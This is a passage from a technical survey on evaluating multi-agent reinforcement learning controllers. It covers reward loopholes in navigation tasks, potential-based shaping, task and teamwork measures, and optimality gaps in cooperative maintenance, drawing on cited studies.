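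Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, report agents that exploited such a loophole. The agents move through a grid with obstacles and get a new goal each time they reach one. A route planner marks waypoints, and an agent earns 0.01 whenever it steps onto one. Abboud and Gal trained the agents on a second reward, which a neural network learned from the first. The agents discovered they could collect the waypoint reward about half the time by moving back and forth.

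With 16 agents, this method reached a total waypoint reward of 2,156, compared with 1,307 and 1,213 for two alternatives, so it was clearly the best judged by the reward curve. But the team reached only 0.002 goals per step, or about one goal in every two episodes of 256 steps. Abboud and Gal raised this to about eight goals per episode by making the agents explore more, but they note that more exploration can lower the final reward. They report goal counts only for their own method, so we can't tell whether the teams with lower reward curves reached more goals.

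Agents can also get stuck without earning extra reward. *G-MAPP* (2026) describes how a robot may spiral forever without reaching its goal, a known weakness of hand-written controllers that use a vector field to steer around obstacles. *Robot Navigation using Reinforcement Learning and Slow Feature Analysis* (2012) warns that a single robot's learned policy can contain loops that the robot never escapes.

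Su and Aouf (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-UAV Navigation in Complex Environments via Systematic Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built automatic tests for such behaviour into a controller for two drones in a maze. The tests look for four patterns:

- hovering in a small area
- revisiting the same places
- getting stuck behind an obstacle near the goal
- wandering widely without getting closer

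When a test detects one of these, the controller overrides the learned policy and steers the drone somewhere new. In one maze, the success rate reached about 80% by the end of training with this override and about 40% without it, though each figure seems to come from a single training run.

A steady 60° spiral would probably pass all four tests, because the drone keeps reaching new places and getting closer to the goal. Su and Aouf also reward a drone for flying towards a visible goal, in proportion to the cosine of the angle between its direction and the goal. At constant speed, a drone on the spiral earns this reward at half the rate of one flying straight to the goal, but for twice as long, so the undiscounted total is the same. Their penalty on the current distance does differ between the two paths.

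### What potential-based shaping guarantees for a team

Progress rewards are usually an addition to some other reward, such as a bonus for arriving. A standard way to add them safely is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced for single agents in 1999. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

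When these rewards are discounted by γ and added up, everything cancels except the first and last terms:

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

If the potential at the end is zero, or the episode never ends and the potential is bounded, only −Φ(s_0) remains. This term depends only on the starting state, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the single-agent proofs to several agents. If each agent's return shifts by a constant, a policy change that did not increase an agent's return before the shift still does not increase it, so the Nash equilibria stay the same. In a team with one shared reward, the ranking of all joint policies also stays the same, so the globally optimal policy does not change.

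According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), each agent's shaping potential must depend on the state and not on what the other agents do. A bonus for agent 1 whenever agent 2 does well can change the equilibria, so researchers should report it as a change to the problem. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that for any shaping reward without the potential-based form, there may be a game whose equilibria it changes, though it need not change them in every game.

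The guarantee also doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will learn. Shaping changes how they explore, so it could lead them to a better or worse equilibrium. *SAT-MARL* (2020) notes that performance may improve or worsen. In the climbing game, for example, the bad equilibrium worth 7 per round would still exist after shaping.

Potential-based shaping makes a reward curve less informative about the route. Suppose a robot starts 10 units from the target, the potential is minus the distance to the target, and γ = 0.99 per second. The discounted shaping rewards add up to exactly 10 whether the robot takes the straight path, spirals in, or stands still forever. The stationary robot reaches that total because it earns 0.1 every second.

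Suppose the original reward is 1 on arrival. After discounting, that reward is worth 0.90 on the straight path and 0.82 on the spiral, a difference of nearly 10%. With the shaping reward included, the returns are 10.90 and 10.82, a difference of less than 1%. It is therefore better to train with the shaping reward but plot the return without it.

The simple progress reward d_t − d_{t+1} has the potential-based form only if γ = 1. The 5% difference in the spiral example arises because the learner discounts by 0.99 while the reward is undiscounted. *SAT-MARL* has the same mismatch, using γ = 1 in the shaping reward and γ = 0.95 in most of the learning. It acknowledges that the guarantee doesn't strictly apply, but the practical effect seemed negligible in its test.

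Abboud and Gal prove a similar result for deterministic environments. If a new reward ranks every possible course of events in the same order as the old one, the equilibria stay the same. But the new reward also keeps the flaws of the original, so if agents can gain by moving back and forth under the old reward, they still can under the new one.

### Measures that expose a slow approach

An experimenter can record the agents' positions during evaluation and calculate several measures that don't depend on the reward:

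- **Arrival time** is the first moment at which an agent comes within a chosen distance of its target.
- **Settling time**, as *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* defines it, is the earliest moment after which the agent stays within that distance until the episode ends. It is infinite if there is no such moment.
- **Path ratio** is the length of the agent's path divided by the length of the shortest feasible path.
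- **Final distance** is how far the agent is from its target when the episode ends.
- **Slowest agent's time** is the latest arrival time in the team.

The next table applies the first four to a robot that starts 10 m from its target in a 30 s episode. For simplicity, the robot must reach the target exactly.

| Behaviour | Undiscounted progress return | Arrival time | Settling time | Path ratio | Final distance |
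|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives straight there and stops | 10 | 10 s | 10 s | 1 | 0 m |
| Follows the 60° spiral | 10 | 20 s | 20 s | 2 | 0 m |
| Overshoots by 3 m and comes back | 10 | 10 s | 16 s | 1.6 | 0 m |
| Waits 10 s, then drives straight there | 10 | 20 s | 20 s | 1 | 0 m |
| Drives to within 1 m, then circles | 9 | never | never | not defined | 1 m |

The robot that circles forever gets 90% of the best return without reaching the target. No single measure in the table separates all five behaviours. The robot that waits can't be identified from its path ratio, or the one that overshoots from its arrival time.

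Leaving agents that never arrive out of the average arrival time makes a controller look better if it fails on the hardest cases. Counting their arrival times as infinite makes the average useless. The simplest solution is to report the success rate next to the arrival times.

*Robot Navigation using Reinforcement Learning and Slow Feature Analysis* combines whether the robot arrives and how long it takes into a score between 0 and 1. For a single starting point, the score amounts to γ raised to the power of the robot's delay relative to the optimal policy, or 0 if the robot never arrives. With γ = 0.99 per second, the spiral's 10 s delay gives a score of 0.90.

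Success also depends on how arrival is defined. In one of Su and Aouf's mazes, both drones reached their goals in all 20 test episodes but finished an average of 1.54 m away. The goal must therefore be a fairly wide area, and a drone circling inside it would count as a success. Episodes have to continue after the first arrival to show whether the agent stays.

A team's average can hide one agent that is far behind. If four robots arrive after 10, 10, 10 and 30 s, the sum is 60 s, the same as if all four had taken 15 s. A reward based on the sum, like the time penalty in *GAMBIT*, is the same in both cases. If the job is complete only when every robot is in place, the first team takes twice as long.

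Su and Aouf report an extreme example. In an unfamiliar maze, a simpler version of their controller got the first drone to its goal in 14 of 20 episodes, but both drones arrived in only five. The average final distance was 17.6 m across both drones and 31.5 m for the second, so the first drone's average must have been about 3.7 m. Su and Aouf also measure the gap between the two arrival times, but only in episodes where both drones arrive, which leaves out the worst cases.

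### When a curved path is the right one

A high path ratio is evidence of a problem only if a shorter path was possible. Suppose a vehicle that can't reverse and has a minimum turning radius of 2 m starts facing away from a target 10 m away. Its shortest path is a wide turn followed by a straight line, about 17.1 m long. The ratio of this path to the straight-line distance is 1.71, not much better than the spiral's, but its ratio to the shortest feasible path is 1.

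Moving fluids can also make the direct route a bad choice. In *Multi-agent rendezvous in fluid flows via reinforcement learning*, Li, Qiu and Zhao (2026) trained agents to meet in water full of vortices. Agents that headed straight for each other could get trapped in separate vortices. The learned strategy was less direct but brought the agents together significantly more often.

Even a good plan can include a long period without visible progress. In the largest maze that Huang and colleagues tested, the best solution from reinforcement learning hardly reduced the largest distance between a particle and the gathering point for the first 500 steps. It still needed less than half as many movements as the best of their other algorithms. A test that stopped the controller after 300 steps without progress would have rejected this solution.

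The reference path also has to account for the other agents. If two robots need the same narrow doorway, each may be able to follow its shortest path alone but not while the other does the same, so one has to wait or go round. The experimenter should plan the reference paths for the whole team together, under the same speed limits, turning limits and safety distances that the controller has to obey.

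The agents' paths also depend on what they can see. *COME TOGETHER* (2019) simulates a gathering of agents that each see only their nearby neighbours. Their paths are jagged until they are all close enough to see one another, and then become straight. A planner that knows every position from the start could avoid much of the jaggedness, but agents with such limited sight may not be able to.

Koifman and colleagues compared the learned controller with a hand-written rule that provably gathers a swarm of any size. In the hardest test, with 30 agents, the rule took 1,629 steps on average and always succeeded. The learned controller took 1,173 steps, or 28% fewer, but succeeded only 91.6% of the time. The rule is a fair reference because it uses only what the agents can sense, though it isn't the fastest possible method.

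## When the return is high but the task is not done well

Agents can settle on a policy, take direct routes and earn a high return and still do the task badly. The reward may leave out something the user needs, a gain on one goal may offset a loss on another, or an average may hide the agents or episodes that fail. Separate measures of the task and of the agents' teamwork can reveal these problems, although they can also mislead.

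### Requirements missing from the reward

In Level-Based Foraging, a standard test problem, agents on a grid collect food. Each agent and each piece of food has a level. Agents next to a piece of food can collect it only if the combined level of those trying at the same moment is at least the food's level. The return depends on how much food the team collects, up to a maximum of 1, and not on how long the agents take or how often their attempts fail.

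Cardei and colleagues trained two-agent teams on this problem, with five runs per algorithm. Two of the algorithms, MAPPO and independent Q-learning (IQL), reached almost the same return. MAPPO agents learn separate policies using a centralised critic. Each IQL agent learns the values of its own actions and treats its partner as part of the environment.

| | MAPPO | IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 0.984 | 0.994 |
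| Share of collection attempts that failed | 53% | 19% |
| Food collected per step | 0.167 | 0.194 |

When the agents could see only part of the grid, the returns were again close, at 0.981 and 0.990. But the MAPPO team failed in 51% of its attempts, compared with 24% for the IQL team, which also collected food about 20% faster. Both teams are nearly perfect for a user who only wants the food collected within the 50-step limit, but the reward leaves out speed, which matters to a user who needs the food quickly.

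A small change to a formula can have the same effect. Farama's reward in *Simple Spread* subtracts the distance from each landmark to its nearest robot. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (Akella, 2025) uses the same environment but writes this term as the distance from each robot to its nearest landmark. Under that formula, three robots crowded around one landmark would lose almost nothing except collision penalties. This is probably an error in the description, but a designer who made the same error in code could get an excellent reward curve from robots that ignore two of the landmarks.

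### Weighted sums that trade one goal for another

Most rewards add up several weighted terms, and the weights determine how much progress on one goal makes up for a loss on another. Akella added a bonus of 0.5 to Farama's reward for each covered landmark, and another bonus for getting close to one. The experiment compared MAPPO with IPPO, a similar method without the centralised critic, and with independent agents that also learned extra rewards for themselves. Each method had three training runs.

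| Method | Average reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 1.92 | 0.27 |
| IPPO | −23.19 | 0.96 |
| Independent agents with learned rewards | −24.20 | 0.89 |

MAPPO has by far the highest reward and the worst coverage. Akella interprets this as a sophisticated strategy that minimises the total distance, but does not report distances, collisions and bonuses separately, so this can't be confirmed. Farama's own reward cannot exceed zero, so MAPPO's positive average must include bonuses. Since MAPPO's robots covered so few landmarks, they probably earned much of their bonus by staying near landmarks without covering them. None of the three methods completed the task, since even IPPO left about two landmarks uncovered on average.

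A reward's weights make it easy to calculate how much progress on one goal makes up for a shortfall in another. *AssemblyGrid v1* (Bahrpeyma, Heik and Reichelt, 2026) simulates a factory in which robots pass parts to one another and team up for some operations. The training reward gives 2 points when robots start an operation, 3 when they complete it and 11 when they deliver a product, plus 0.1 for each of these events. In a scenario with two operations per product, the robots earn 10.4 points for assembling a product and another 11.1 for delivering it, apart from small rewards for handling parts. Assembling two products without delivering either therefore earns 20.8 points, almost as much as the 21.5 for assembling and delivering one.

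A limit of four unfinished products stops the robots from collecting these points indefinitely. Bahrpeyma and colleagues also judge controllers mainly by the number of products delivered, so undelivered products do not count in the evaluation.

### Averages that conceal failures

Na, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory-Class-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of StarCraft units whose mix of unit types changed at random for each battle. They warn that a team may specialise in some mixes and fail with others, yet still have a high average win rate. With four equally common mixes, for example, a 75% win rate could mean that the team wins three quarters of its battles with every mix, or that it always wins with three and always loses with the fourth.

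Na and colleagues therefore compared average returns, which separated the methods more clearly than win rates did. Before rescaling, the reward includes 10 points for each enemy defeated and −5 for each unit lost. In a five-against-five battle, these terms give 15 points to a team that loses after defeating four enemies and −25 to one that defeats none, although both count as losses in the win rate. But the average return also combines all the mixes, so it too can hide a method that does well on only some of them. Separate results for each mix would show whether it does.

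A completion rate can also look high because its denominator excludes some failures. In the factory simulation, new orders arrive on a fixed schedule, but the factory loses any order that arrives when too many products are already in progress. Bahrpeyma and colleagues tested a simple hand-written controller with one order every 5 steps for 400 steps. It completed 78% of the products it accepted but delivered only 14.6 products on average, about 18% of the roughly 80 orders.

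The completion rate is also insensitive to changes in output. When robots had to keep more clearance from one another, average deliveries fell 8%, from 15.2 to 13.9, while the completion rate only fell from 79% to 78%. A slower controller delivers fewer orders but also accepts fewer, so the ratio between them stays about the same.

Averaging the return over agents can also hide an agent that contributes nothing. If the team shares a reward, that agent gets the same return as its teammates, so even a separate reward curve for each agent would not reveal it.

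### When the choice of summary changes the winner

When an outcome varies during an episode, its average and its final value can rank teams differently. Suppose one team covers two landmarks throughout a 25-step episode, while another covers none for 15 steps and all three for the last ten. The first team has the higher average, 2 against 1.2, but the second is ahead at the final step, 3 against 2. The right measure depends on whether the user needs continuous coverage or only the final arrangement.

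*Metric Aggregation Divergence* (Zhang, Nie and Zhao, 2026) studies projects that use one summary to search for a policy and another to choose the winner. The experiments used evolutionary search on simulated populations, not reinforcement learning, but the same mismatch can occur when researchers train and compare multi-agent controllers. In a simple ecological model, inconsistent summaries led to the wrong policy in 83% of 300 runs. The model was deliberately made susceptible to this mismatch by having outcomes that rise and fall over time.

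They also reproduced the structure of EpidemiOptim, a published tool for planning epidemic restrictions. Its search scores policies while they still make some random choices. The final selection removes that randomness and combines the costs under a different rule. The two stages ranked different policies first in 64% of 500 runs. The policies differed mainly in the threshold for starting restrictions. This threshold averaged about 2%, and the average shift between stages was 0.44 percentage points.

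Changing the summary does not always change which policy wins. Zhang and colleagues found the same winner under two summaries in a business simulation, where the summaries ranked the policies almost identically (correlation 0.991). When summaries measure different things, running more episodes makes the estimate of each one more precise but does not resolve the disagreement between them.

### Four kinds of process diagnostic

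A process diagnostic measures how agents work together. Cardei and colleagues group these diagnostics into four kinds and apply them to foraging, a simulated warehouse and a task-allocation problem of their own.

| Kind | Task allocation | Foraging | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference and redundancy | Several agents choose the same task | Failed or badly timed attempts to collect food | Blocked moves |
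| Coordinated task completion | Tasks completed per step | Food collected, in total and per step | Deliveries, in total and per step |
| Participation and division of labour | Number of different tasks that agents take on at once | Balance of successful work; variety of partners | How evenly the robots share the deliveries |
| Coordination efficiency | Agents forced to idle | Delay between the moment when agents could collect food and the moment when they do | Steps per delivery; share of inactive steps |

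The task-allocation problem is called the Spatial Task Allocation Testbed, or STAT. All the agents start at the same point and can see the full state. A free agent chooses a task, travels to it, works on it for a fixed time and then chooses another. If several agents choose the same task at once, the nearest one gets it and the others idle for that step. There are no obstacles or collisions, so the main difficulty is deciding which agent does which task.

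Let n_t(j) be the number of agents that choose task j at decision point t. The number of conflicts is the number of tasks that more than one agent chooses:

K_t = Σ_j 1[n_t(j) > 1]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. The number of agents forced to idle, F_t, counts everyone who loses a conflict:

F_t = Σ_j max(n_t(j) − 1, 0)

If five agents choose tasks A, A, A, B and C, there is one conflict and two agents have to idle. If they choose A, A, B, B and C, there are two conflicts but still two idle agents. The number of conflicts is therefore the number of tasks the agents compete for, which can differ from the number of agents that lose a turn through forced idling.

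Comparisons between different problems need a common denominator, because a longer episode gives agents more chances to clash. Cardei and colleagues therefore also divide the total number of forced idles by the number of decision points:

F_opp = (1/|T_opp|) Σ_t F_t

T_opp is the set of decision points in the episode.

In STAT, the number of different tasks that agents take on at once adds little information beyond throughput, the number of tasks completed per step. Each task goes to exactly one agent, so the average number of new assignments per step nearly equals throughput. For one method with five agents, the published diversity score is 0.109 per agent, and throughput divided by five is 0.108.

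### Similar returns with different teamwork

Cardei and colleagues tested nine algorithms on nine versions of STAT, with three to nine agents and six to 100 tasks. One algorithm was too slow for all but three versions, which left 276 pairs of algorithms to compare. The average returns differed by at most 1% in 121 pairs. Of these, 31 differed at least twofold in conflicts and 38 at least twofold in forced idling. Nine pairs differed at least fivefold in one or both.

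The smallest version, with three agents and six tasks, is one of the clearest examples. IPPO and MAA2C, another actor-critic method, had similar average returns of 214.9 and 213.8, but at each decision point an average of 0.04 agents had to idle under IPPO, compared with 0.23 under MAA2C.

The returns are so close because the reward deducts 1 point from each agent at every step in which it does not complete a task, whether it is travelling, working or idle. Forced idling therefore lowers the return only if it delays a completion. Even delaying the whole team by one step lowers the return by only about 3 points out of 215. MAA2C completed about 6% fewer tasks per step than IPPO, but its return was only 0.5% lower.

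The 121 pairs overstate the amount of independent evidence, because MAPPO and IPPO have identical published results in seven of the nine versions. Perhaps this is because every agent sees the full state, so the centralised critic has no extra information. Removing the duplicates leaves 98 pairs. Forced idling per decision point differs at least twofold in 28 of them, which is still nearly 30%. In the version with 100 tasks, the 95% intervals extend 2–4% on either side of the average returns, which is too wide to show that two methods are within 1% of each other.

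The diagnostics also help explain why performance changes with the size of the problem. On larger maps, return and throughput fell but conflicts did not generally increase, which suggests that the drop came from longer journeys rather than poorer task choices. Adding agents, however, increased conflicts. With 12 tasks, increasing the MAPPO team from three agents to five raised forced idling from 0.17 to 0.27 per decision point.

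The team of five agents was faster than the team of three, completing 0.56 tasks per step instead of 0.41. But its return was lower, at 507.4 instead of 512.9, because five agents lost points at each step instead of three. Ranking the two teams by return therefore puts them in the wrong order for a user who cares mainly about speed.

### Why fewer conflicts can mean less work

Agents may score well on a process diagnostic only because they are doing very little. Cardei and colleagues found this in a simulated warehouse where four robots carry shelves to delivery points.

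| | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Share of forward moves that were blocked | 0.16% | 2.27% |
| Deliveries per episode | 0.12 | 2.71 |
| Share of inactive steps | 19% | 0% |
| Recorded steps per delivery | 42 | 132 |

MAPPO's robots almost never blocked one another, but they delivered almost nothing. The return in this problem equals the number of deliveries, so the reward curve ranks the methods correctly, and the blocked-move rate would be a misleading measure. The size of the difference is uncertain because each method had only five runs, with 95% intervals of ±0.31 deliveries for MAPPO and ±1.89 for IPPO.

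The recorded steps per delivery are misleading too. Episodes without deliveries count as 0, so a team that never delivers anything gets the best possible score. Cardei and colleagues warn about this and recommend also looking at the number of deliveries.

In the three-agent version of the foraging task where agents could see the whole grid, QMIX had by far the lowest share of failed attempts, at 21%. But it collected an average of only 0.16 pieces of food, while MAPPO and IPPO collected nearly three.

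### What happens when the reward penalises conflicts

STAT's reward contains no explicit penalty for conflicts, which might explain why methods with similar returns differ so much. To test this, Cardei and colleagues retrained three algorithms with five agents and 12 tasks, using the reward

r_train = r_task − λN_loss

N_loss is the number of agents that lose a conflict at that step. They compared λ = 0 with λ = 1 and left the penalty out of the reported return so that both versions were scored the same way.

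| Algorithm | Reduction in conflict rate | Conflict rate with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| FDQN, a central learner that chooses for all agents | 22.4% | 0.076 |
| QMIX | 11.7% | 0.124 |
| IQL | 3.8% | 0.233 |

The task return changed by less than 0.4% for every algorithm, so a plot of it would have shown almost no sign of the change in the agents' behavior. The methods still differed greatly under the penalty. IQL had about three times the conflict rate of FDQN, possibly because IQL's agents choose separately while FDQN plans its agents' choices together. The experiment used only one penalty weight, and a heavier one might have had a larger effect.

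### When equal returns make the difference harmless

It does not matter how two controllers earn their returns if the reward gives the right weight to everything the user cares about, the returns are equal to within a negligible margin, and the controllers will operate under the test conditions. For instance, a user who cares only about STAT's task return gained almost nothing from the 22% reduction in FDQN's conflicts. In that case, optimising a process diagnostic for its own sake would waste effort.

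A team can earn a high return while causing problems that the reward doesn't measure, which is the simplest reason to care how well it does the task. In the two-agent foraging test with full visibility, the failure rates imply about 4.2 attempts per episode for the MAPPO team and 2.5 for the IQL team, though they collected almost the same amount of food. If each attempt put the same wear on a real robot's gripper, the MAPPO team would wear out its grippers about 1.7 times as fast. Idling can also drain batteries or delay other jobs.

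Fairness is another reason. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, describe a fairness score that multiplies the agents' expected returns. It also rewards high totals, so returns of 10 and 1 score higher than returns of 3 and 3. They consider fairness irrelevant when all agents share one reward. This is true of the rewards, but the work can still be uneven. Cardei and colleagues measure how evenly N agents share successful work with

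balance = −Σ_i p_i log p_i / log N

where p_i is agent i's share of the successful contributions. The score is 1 if everyone contributes equally. If one of three robots does 80% of the work and the others do 10% each, it is 0.58. An uneven split may be efficient if one robot is closer to the work. It is a problem if that robot wears out first, if the robots have different owners, or if the team has to keep working when its busiest member breaks down.

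Conflicts over tasks that barely affect the return in a small team may also matter more in a larger one. On STAT's largest map, with 25 tasks and five agents, FDQN and IQL had returns of 858 and 854, 0.4% apart, but IQL's agents had to idle more than three times as often. With nine agents, the returns were 910 and 872, a gap of 4%. The conflicts in the smaller team may have been an early sign of this wider gap, because more agents have more opportunities to choose the same task.

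This is weak evidence about transfer because Cardei and colleagues retrained the agents for each team size. The foraging results also show the opposite pattern. With two agents, IQL had fewer failed attempts than MAPPO, but in the three-agent version with full visibility, its return was 0.303, against 0.984 for MAPPO. Differences in teamwork are a good reason to test controllers with a larger team, but they do not predict which one will do better.

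### How to choose task-level measures

In Akella's results, MAPPO does better on reward and IPPO does better on landmark coverage, so someone who chose the measure after seeing the results could declare either one the winner. It is safer to choose the measure before training. The table lists some common measures and what each can miss.

| Measure | Definition | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Episodes in which the team completes the whole job, divided by all episodes | How close the failures came |
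| Coverage | Landmarks covered, divided by all landmarks | Whether the team ever covers all of them at once |
| Throughput | Tasks completed, divided by time | Whether some tasks wait much longer than others |
| Demand met | Products delivered, divided by all orders, including lost ones | How late the deliveries are |

Coverage and success rate can be very different. A team that always covers two of three landmarks has 67% coverage and never succeeds. A team that covers all three in two thirds of episodes and none in the rest also has 67% coverage, but its success rate is 67%.

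A practical way to choose measures is as follows:

1. **Write down what the user needs, with numbers.** For the landmark robots, this might be "cover all three landmarks within 20 steps in at least 95% of episodes, without collisions". Moving agents may also need limits on arrival time and path length.
2. **Define each measure from recorded positions and events.** The definition should include the denominator, the part of the episode that counts and the treatment of episodes in which nothing succeeds.
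3. **Decide which measure will settle the comparison.** The others can set minimum standards or help explain the result.
4. **Try the measures on controllers of obvious quality.** A warehouse team that never moves would get perfect scores for blocked moves and steps per delivery, so neither measure can be the main one. Deliveries pass this test in the factory simulation. In an easy scenario with two-robot operations, Bahrpeyma and colleagues found that random choices led to 1.3 deliveries on average and a simple rule to 17.3.
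5. **Use the same code for each measure throughout the project.** Zhang and colleagues found that a single shared function removed all the disagreements in their epidemic example and added about 3% to the running time.

Measures of activity need particular care because robots can be busy passing parts around without finishing anything. Bahrpeyma and colleagues therefore report the share of busy robots separately from the number of operations that advance a product. In a small test with a fixed amount of work, running two independent operations at the same time instead of one after the other cut completion time from 11 steps to 8.

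### Why the measures should stay separate from the reward

Training increases whatever the reward counts, even where the reward is mistaken. A separate measure can reveal those mistakes because the agents are not learning to increase it directly. In the traffic-light controller described by Maisonhaute and colleagues, the reward at each junction depends on local traffic and on the rewards of neighbouring junctions. They judged the whole system by average travel time, queue length and the number of vehicles that reached their destinations.

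Separate measures also let researchers compare controllers that had different rewards or none. Designers often change the reward during development, and a return of 200 under one version may mean something different under the next. Planning programs and hand-written rules may not use a reward, but researchers can still count their deliveries. Maisonhaute and colleagues note that popular software tools usually calculate rewards inside the environment, so researchers have to modify or wrap the environment to try a different reward. If they record the underlying events separately, they can apply a new measure to old test runs without retraining.

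A designer may still want to add an important requirement to the reward, since the agents need some incentive to learn it. But a new term creates another trade-off with the existing ones, and the conflict-penalty experiment shows that the effect of adding a term can vary widely between algorithms. The designer therefore has to measure the behaviour separately to find out whether the change worked.

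A task-level measure becomes less independent the more researchers use it to choose settings or algorithms. They should therefore compute the final score on fresh episodes, as they should after choosing the best checkpoint.

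## Measuring the distance from the best possible result

A team of warehouse robots that makes 20 deliveries an hour may be close to the limit, or the same robots might manage 30 with better coordination. To find out, the experimenter has to compare the team's delivery rate with the best possible rate, or with a substitute for it.

### The optimality gap

The optimality gap of a controller π is the return it loses compared with the best allowed controller π*:

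gap(π) = J(π*) − J(π)

Researchers usually give the distance from the best possible result as a percentage of the best return. If the task is to minimize a cost C, the percentage is (C(π) − C*) / C*, where C(π) is the cost under the controller's policy π and C* is the lowest possible cost.

Hardly anyone knows J(π*) exactly, but any upper bound U limits the gap:

gap(π) ≤ U − J(π)

Suppose no controller can have an expected return above 100, and test episodes show with 95% confidence that a particular controller's expected return is at least 90. Then, with the same confidence, that controller's expected return is within 10 of the best possible.

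Percentage gaps can mislead because they depend on where the reward's zero lies. In the climbing game, a return of 175 out of a possible 275 is a gap of 36%. Adding 30 to every payoff leaves the best actions unchanged, but the returns become 925 and 1,025, and the gap shrinks to 10%. The absolute gap is 100 in both cases. A scale from a random controller's return (0%) to the best return (100%) also avoids the problem, because the added constant cancels. The controller scores 72% on that scale with or without the added 30.

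### What different references can support

The table lists references from strongest to weakest. It assumes that the planner and the heuristic obey the same limits as the agents.

| Reference | If the controller scores lower | If the controller scores the same |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | The difference is the gap | The controller is globally optimal |
| Proven upper bound | The gap is at most the difference | The controller is globally optimal |
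| Strong planner without a guarantee | The gap is at least the difference | The gap is unknown |
| Heuristic (a rule of thumb) | The gap is at least the difference | The gap is unknown |

A planner's return is a lower bound on the best possible return, so a good planner is more useful than a heuristic only because it is harder to beat. An experimenter who also has a proven upper bound on the best return can calculate both a minimum and a maximum for the controller's distance from it.

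If the planner sees things that the agents can't, its upper bounds still hold for them, but some of the shortfall may be unavoidable.

### What decentralised maintenance costs

Bhustali and colleagues designed a maintenance problem small enough for a central planner to solve almost optimally. A system has four components and works as long as at least k of them do. If k = 4, every component has to work (a series system), and if k = 1, any single component is enough (a parallel system).

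Each component is undamaged, badly damaged or failed, and it deteriorates at random. Each component has its own agent, which can inspect it, repair it or do nothing. Inspections are sometimes wrong, so the agent works from a belief, the probability of each condition given its observations. Repairs cost 30 to 90, inspections cost 3 to 8, and starting an intervention adds a fixed charge of 4. Each step also adds a cost of 750 times the probability that the whole system has failed. The agents share these costs and try to keep the discounted total low.

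Bhustali and colleagues computed the reference result with SARSOP, a planning program that treats the four agents as one decision-maker with all their information. The program tracks the cost of the best plan found so far, which the lowest possible cost can't exceed, and an optimistic estimate that the lowest possible cost shouldn't fall below. These two values move closer together as the program evaluates more beliefs, and if they meet, the plan is optimal. They had not met when the program reached its 48-hour limit, so the plan is probably close to optimal but not proven to be. Bhustali and colleagues refined it by looking one step ahead and measured its cost in 100,000 simulations.

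They then trained nine algorithms ten times each. Two learn a single controller for the whole system, while the other seven choose the action for each component separately. The "price of decentralisation" is the percentage by which a decentralised controller's cost exceeds that of the central plan. The table shows its average over the best run of each of the seven. The last column compares the same runs with the best heuristic, which inspects some components at regular intervals and repairs those with enough damage.

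| Components that must work | Cost of the central plan | Average gap from the central plan | Average saving over the heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 (series) | 747.5 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 3 of 4 | 303.9 | 2.2% | 13% |
| 2 of 4 | 138.6 | 5.6% | 8% |
| 1 of 4 (parallel) | 50.4 | 10.3% | 21% |

The gap grows steadily as the system needs fewer working components. In the parallel system, the best method was an actor-critic algorithm with a centralised critic and one policy network shared by all agents. Its gap was 6.3%.

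A researcher who compared the decentralised controllers only with the heuristic would have missed this loss and concluded that they did best in the parallel system. Their largest saving over the heuristic, 21%, came in that system, but it was also where they were furthest from the central plan. The heuristic is especially poor there, at 39% above the central plan, compared with 22% in the series system.

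These figures are for each algorithm's best training run. For the median run, the average gap in the parallel system rises to about 16%. Two of the ten runs of one algorithm, independent actor-critic, cost more than four times as much as the central plan.

### How certain the gap is, and what causes it

SARSOP's lower estimate for the parallel system is 43.7, so the central plan's cost of 50.4 could be up to 15% too high. The best decentralised controller cost 53.6, which is between about 6% and 23% above the lowest possible cost. Bhustali and colleagues call the lower estimate approximate, so 23% is not quite a guaranteed maximum. The result for the series system is much less uncertain. Its lower estimate is 727.4, and the decentralised controllers' average cost of 749.5 is only 3% above that. One of them cost 0.1% less than the central plan, a difference well within the sampling error.

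Part of the gap may come from agents knowing less than the central planner, and part from agents learning badly. In the parallel system, the two algorithms that learn a single central controller came within 1% of the central plan in their best runs, so poor learning adds little to the gap there when one agent controls everything. When two or three components had to work, the same algorithms had gaps of 2.2% to 3.7%. With three, they did slightly worse than the average decentralised controller, so decentralisation may explain little of the gap in that system.

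A third algorithm, DCMAC, helps separate the two causes more clearly. It chooses each component's action separately but bases every choice on all the agents' information. At least one optimal central plan is deterministic, so separate choices based on the same information could reproduce it exactly. DCMAC still had a gap of 6.8% in the parallel system, so that gap must come from a failure of learning, probably because the agents were trapped at a local optimum. Its best run maintained only component 2 and let the other three fail, while the central plan maintained components 1 and 2.

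The remaining six algorithms give each agent information about only its own component. Even in their best runs, five of them did worse than DCMAC did by looking after a single component. We don't know how much of their gap is avoidable, because nobody has calculated the lowest cost that agents with such limited information can achieve.

### Why spare components make coordination harder

Bhustali and colleagues explain the pattern with a one-step game. Two components have failed, and each agent decides whether to repair its own. Suppose the repairs cost 30 and 50, and a system failure costs 240.

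| Components repaired | Total cost, parallel system | Total cost, series system |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 240 | 240 |
| Only component 1 | 30 | 270 |
| Only component 2 | 50 | 290 |
| Both | 80 | 80 |

As in the climbing game, each agent at first faces a partner that acts more or less at random. In the parallel system, agent 1's average cost is then 55 if it repairs and 145 if it doesn't, so repairing seems to save 90. In the series system, the averages are 175 and 265, so repairing again seems to save 90. For agent 2, repairing seems to save an average of 70 in both systems.

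Both agents therefore learn to repair in either system. That is the best choice in the series system, but in the parallel system it costs 80, when repairing component 1 alone would cost 30. In a redundant system, the value of a repair depends on what the other agents do, and averaging over their actions loses that information.

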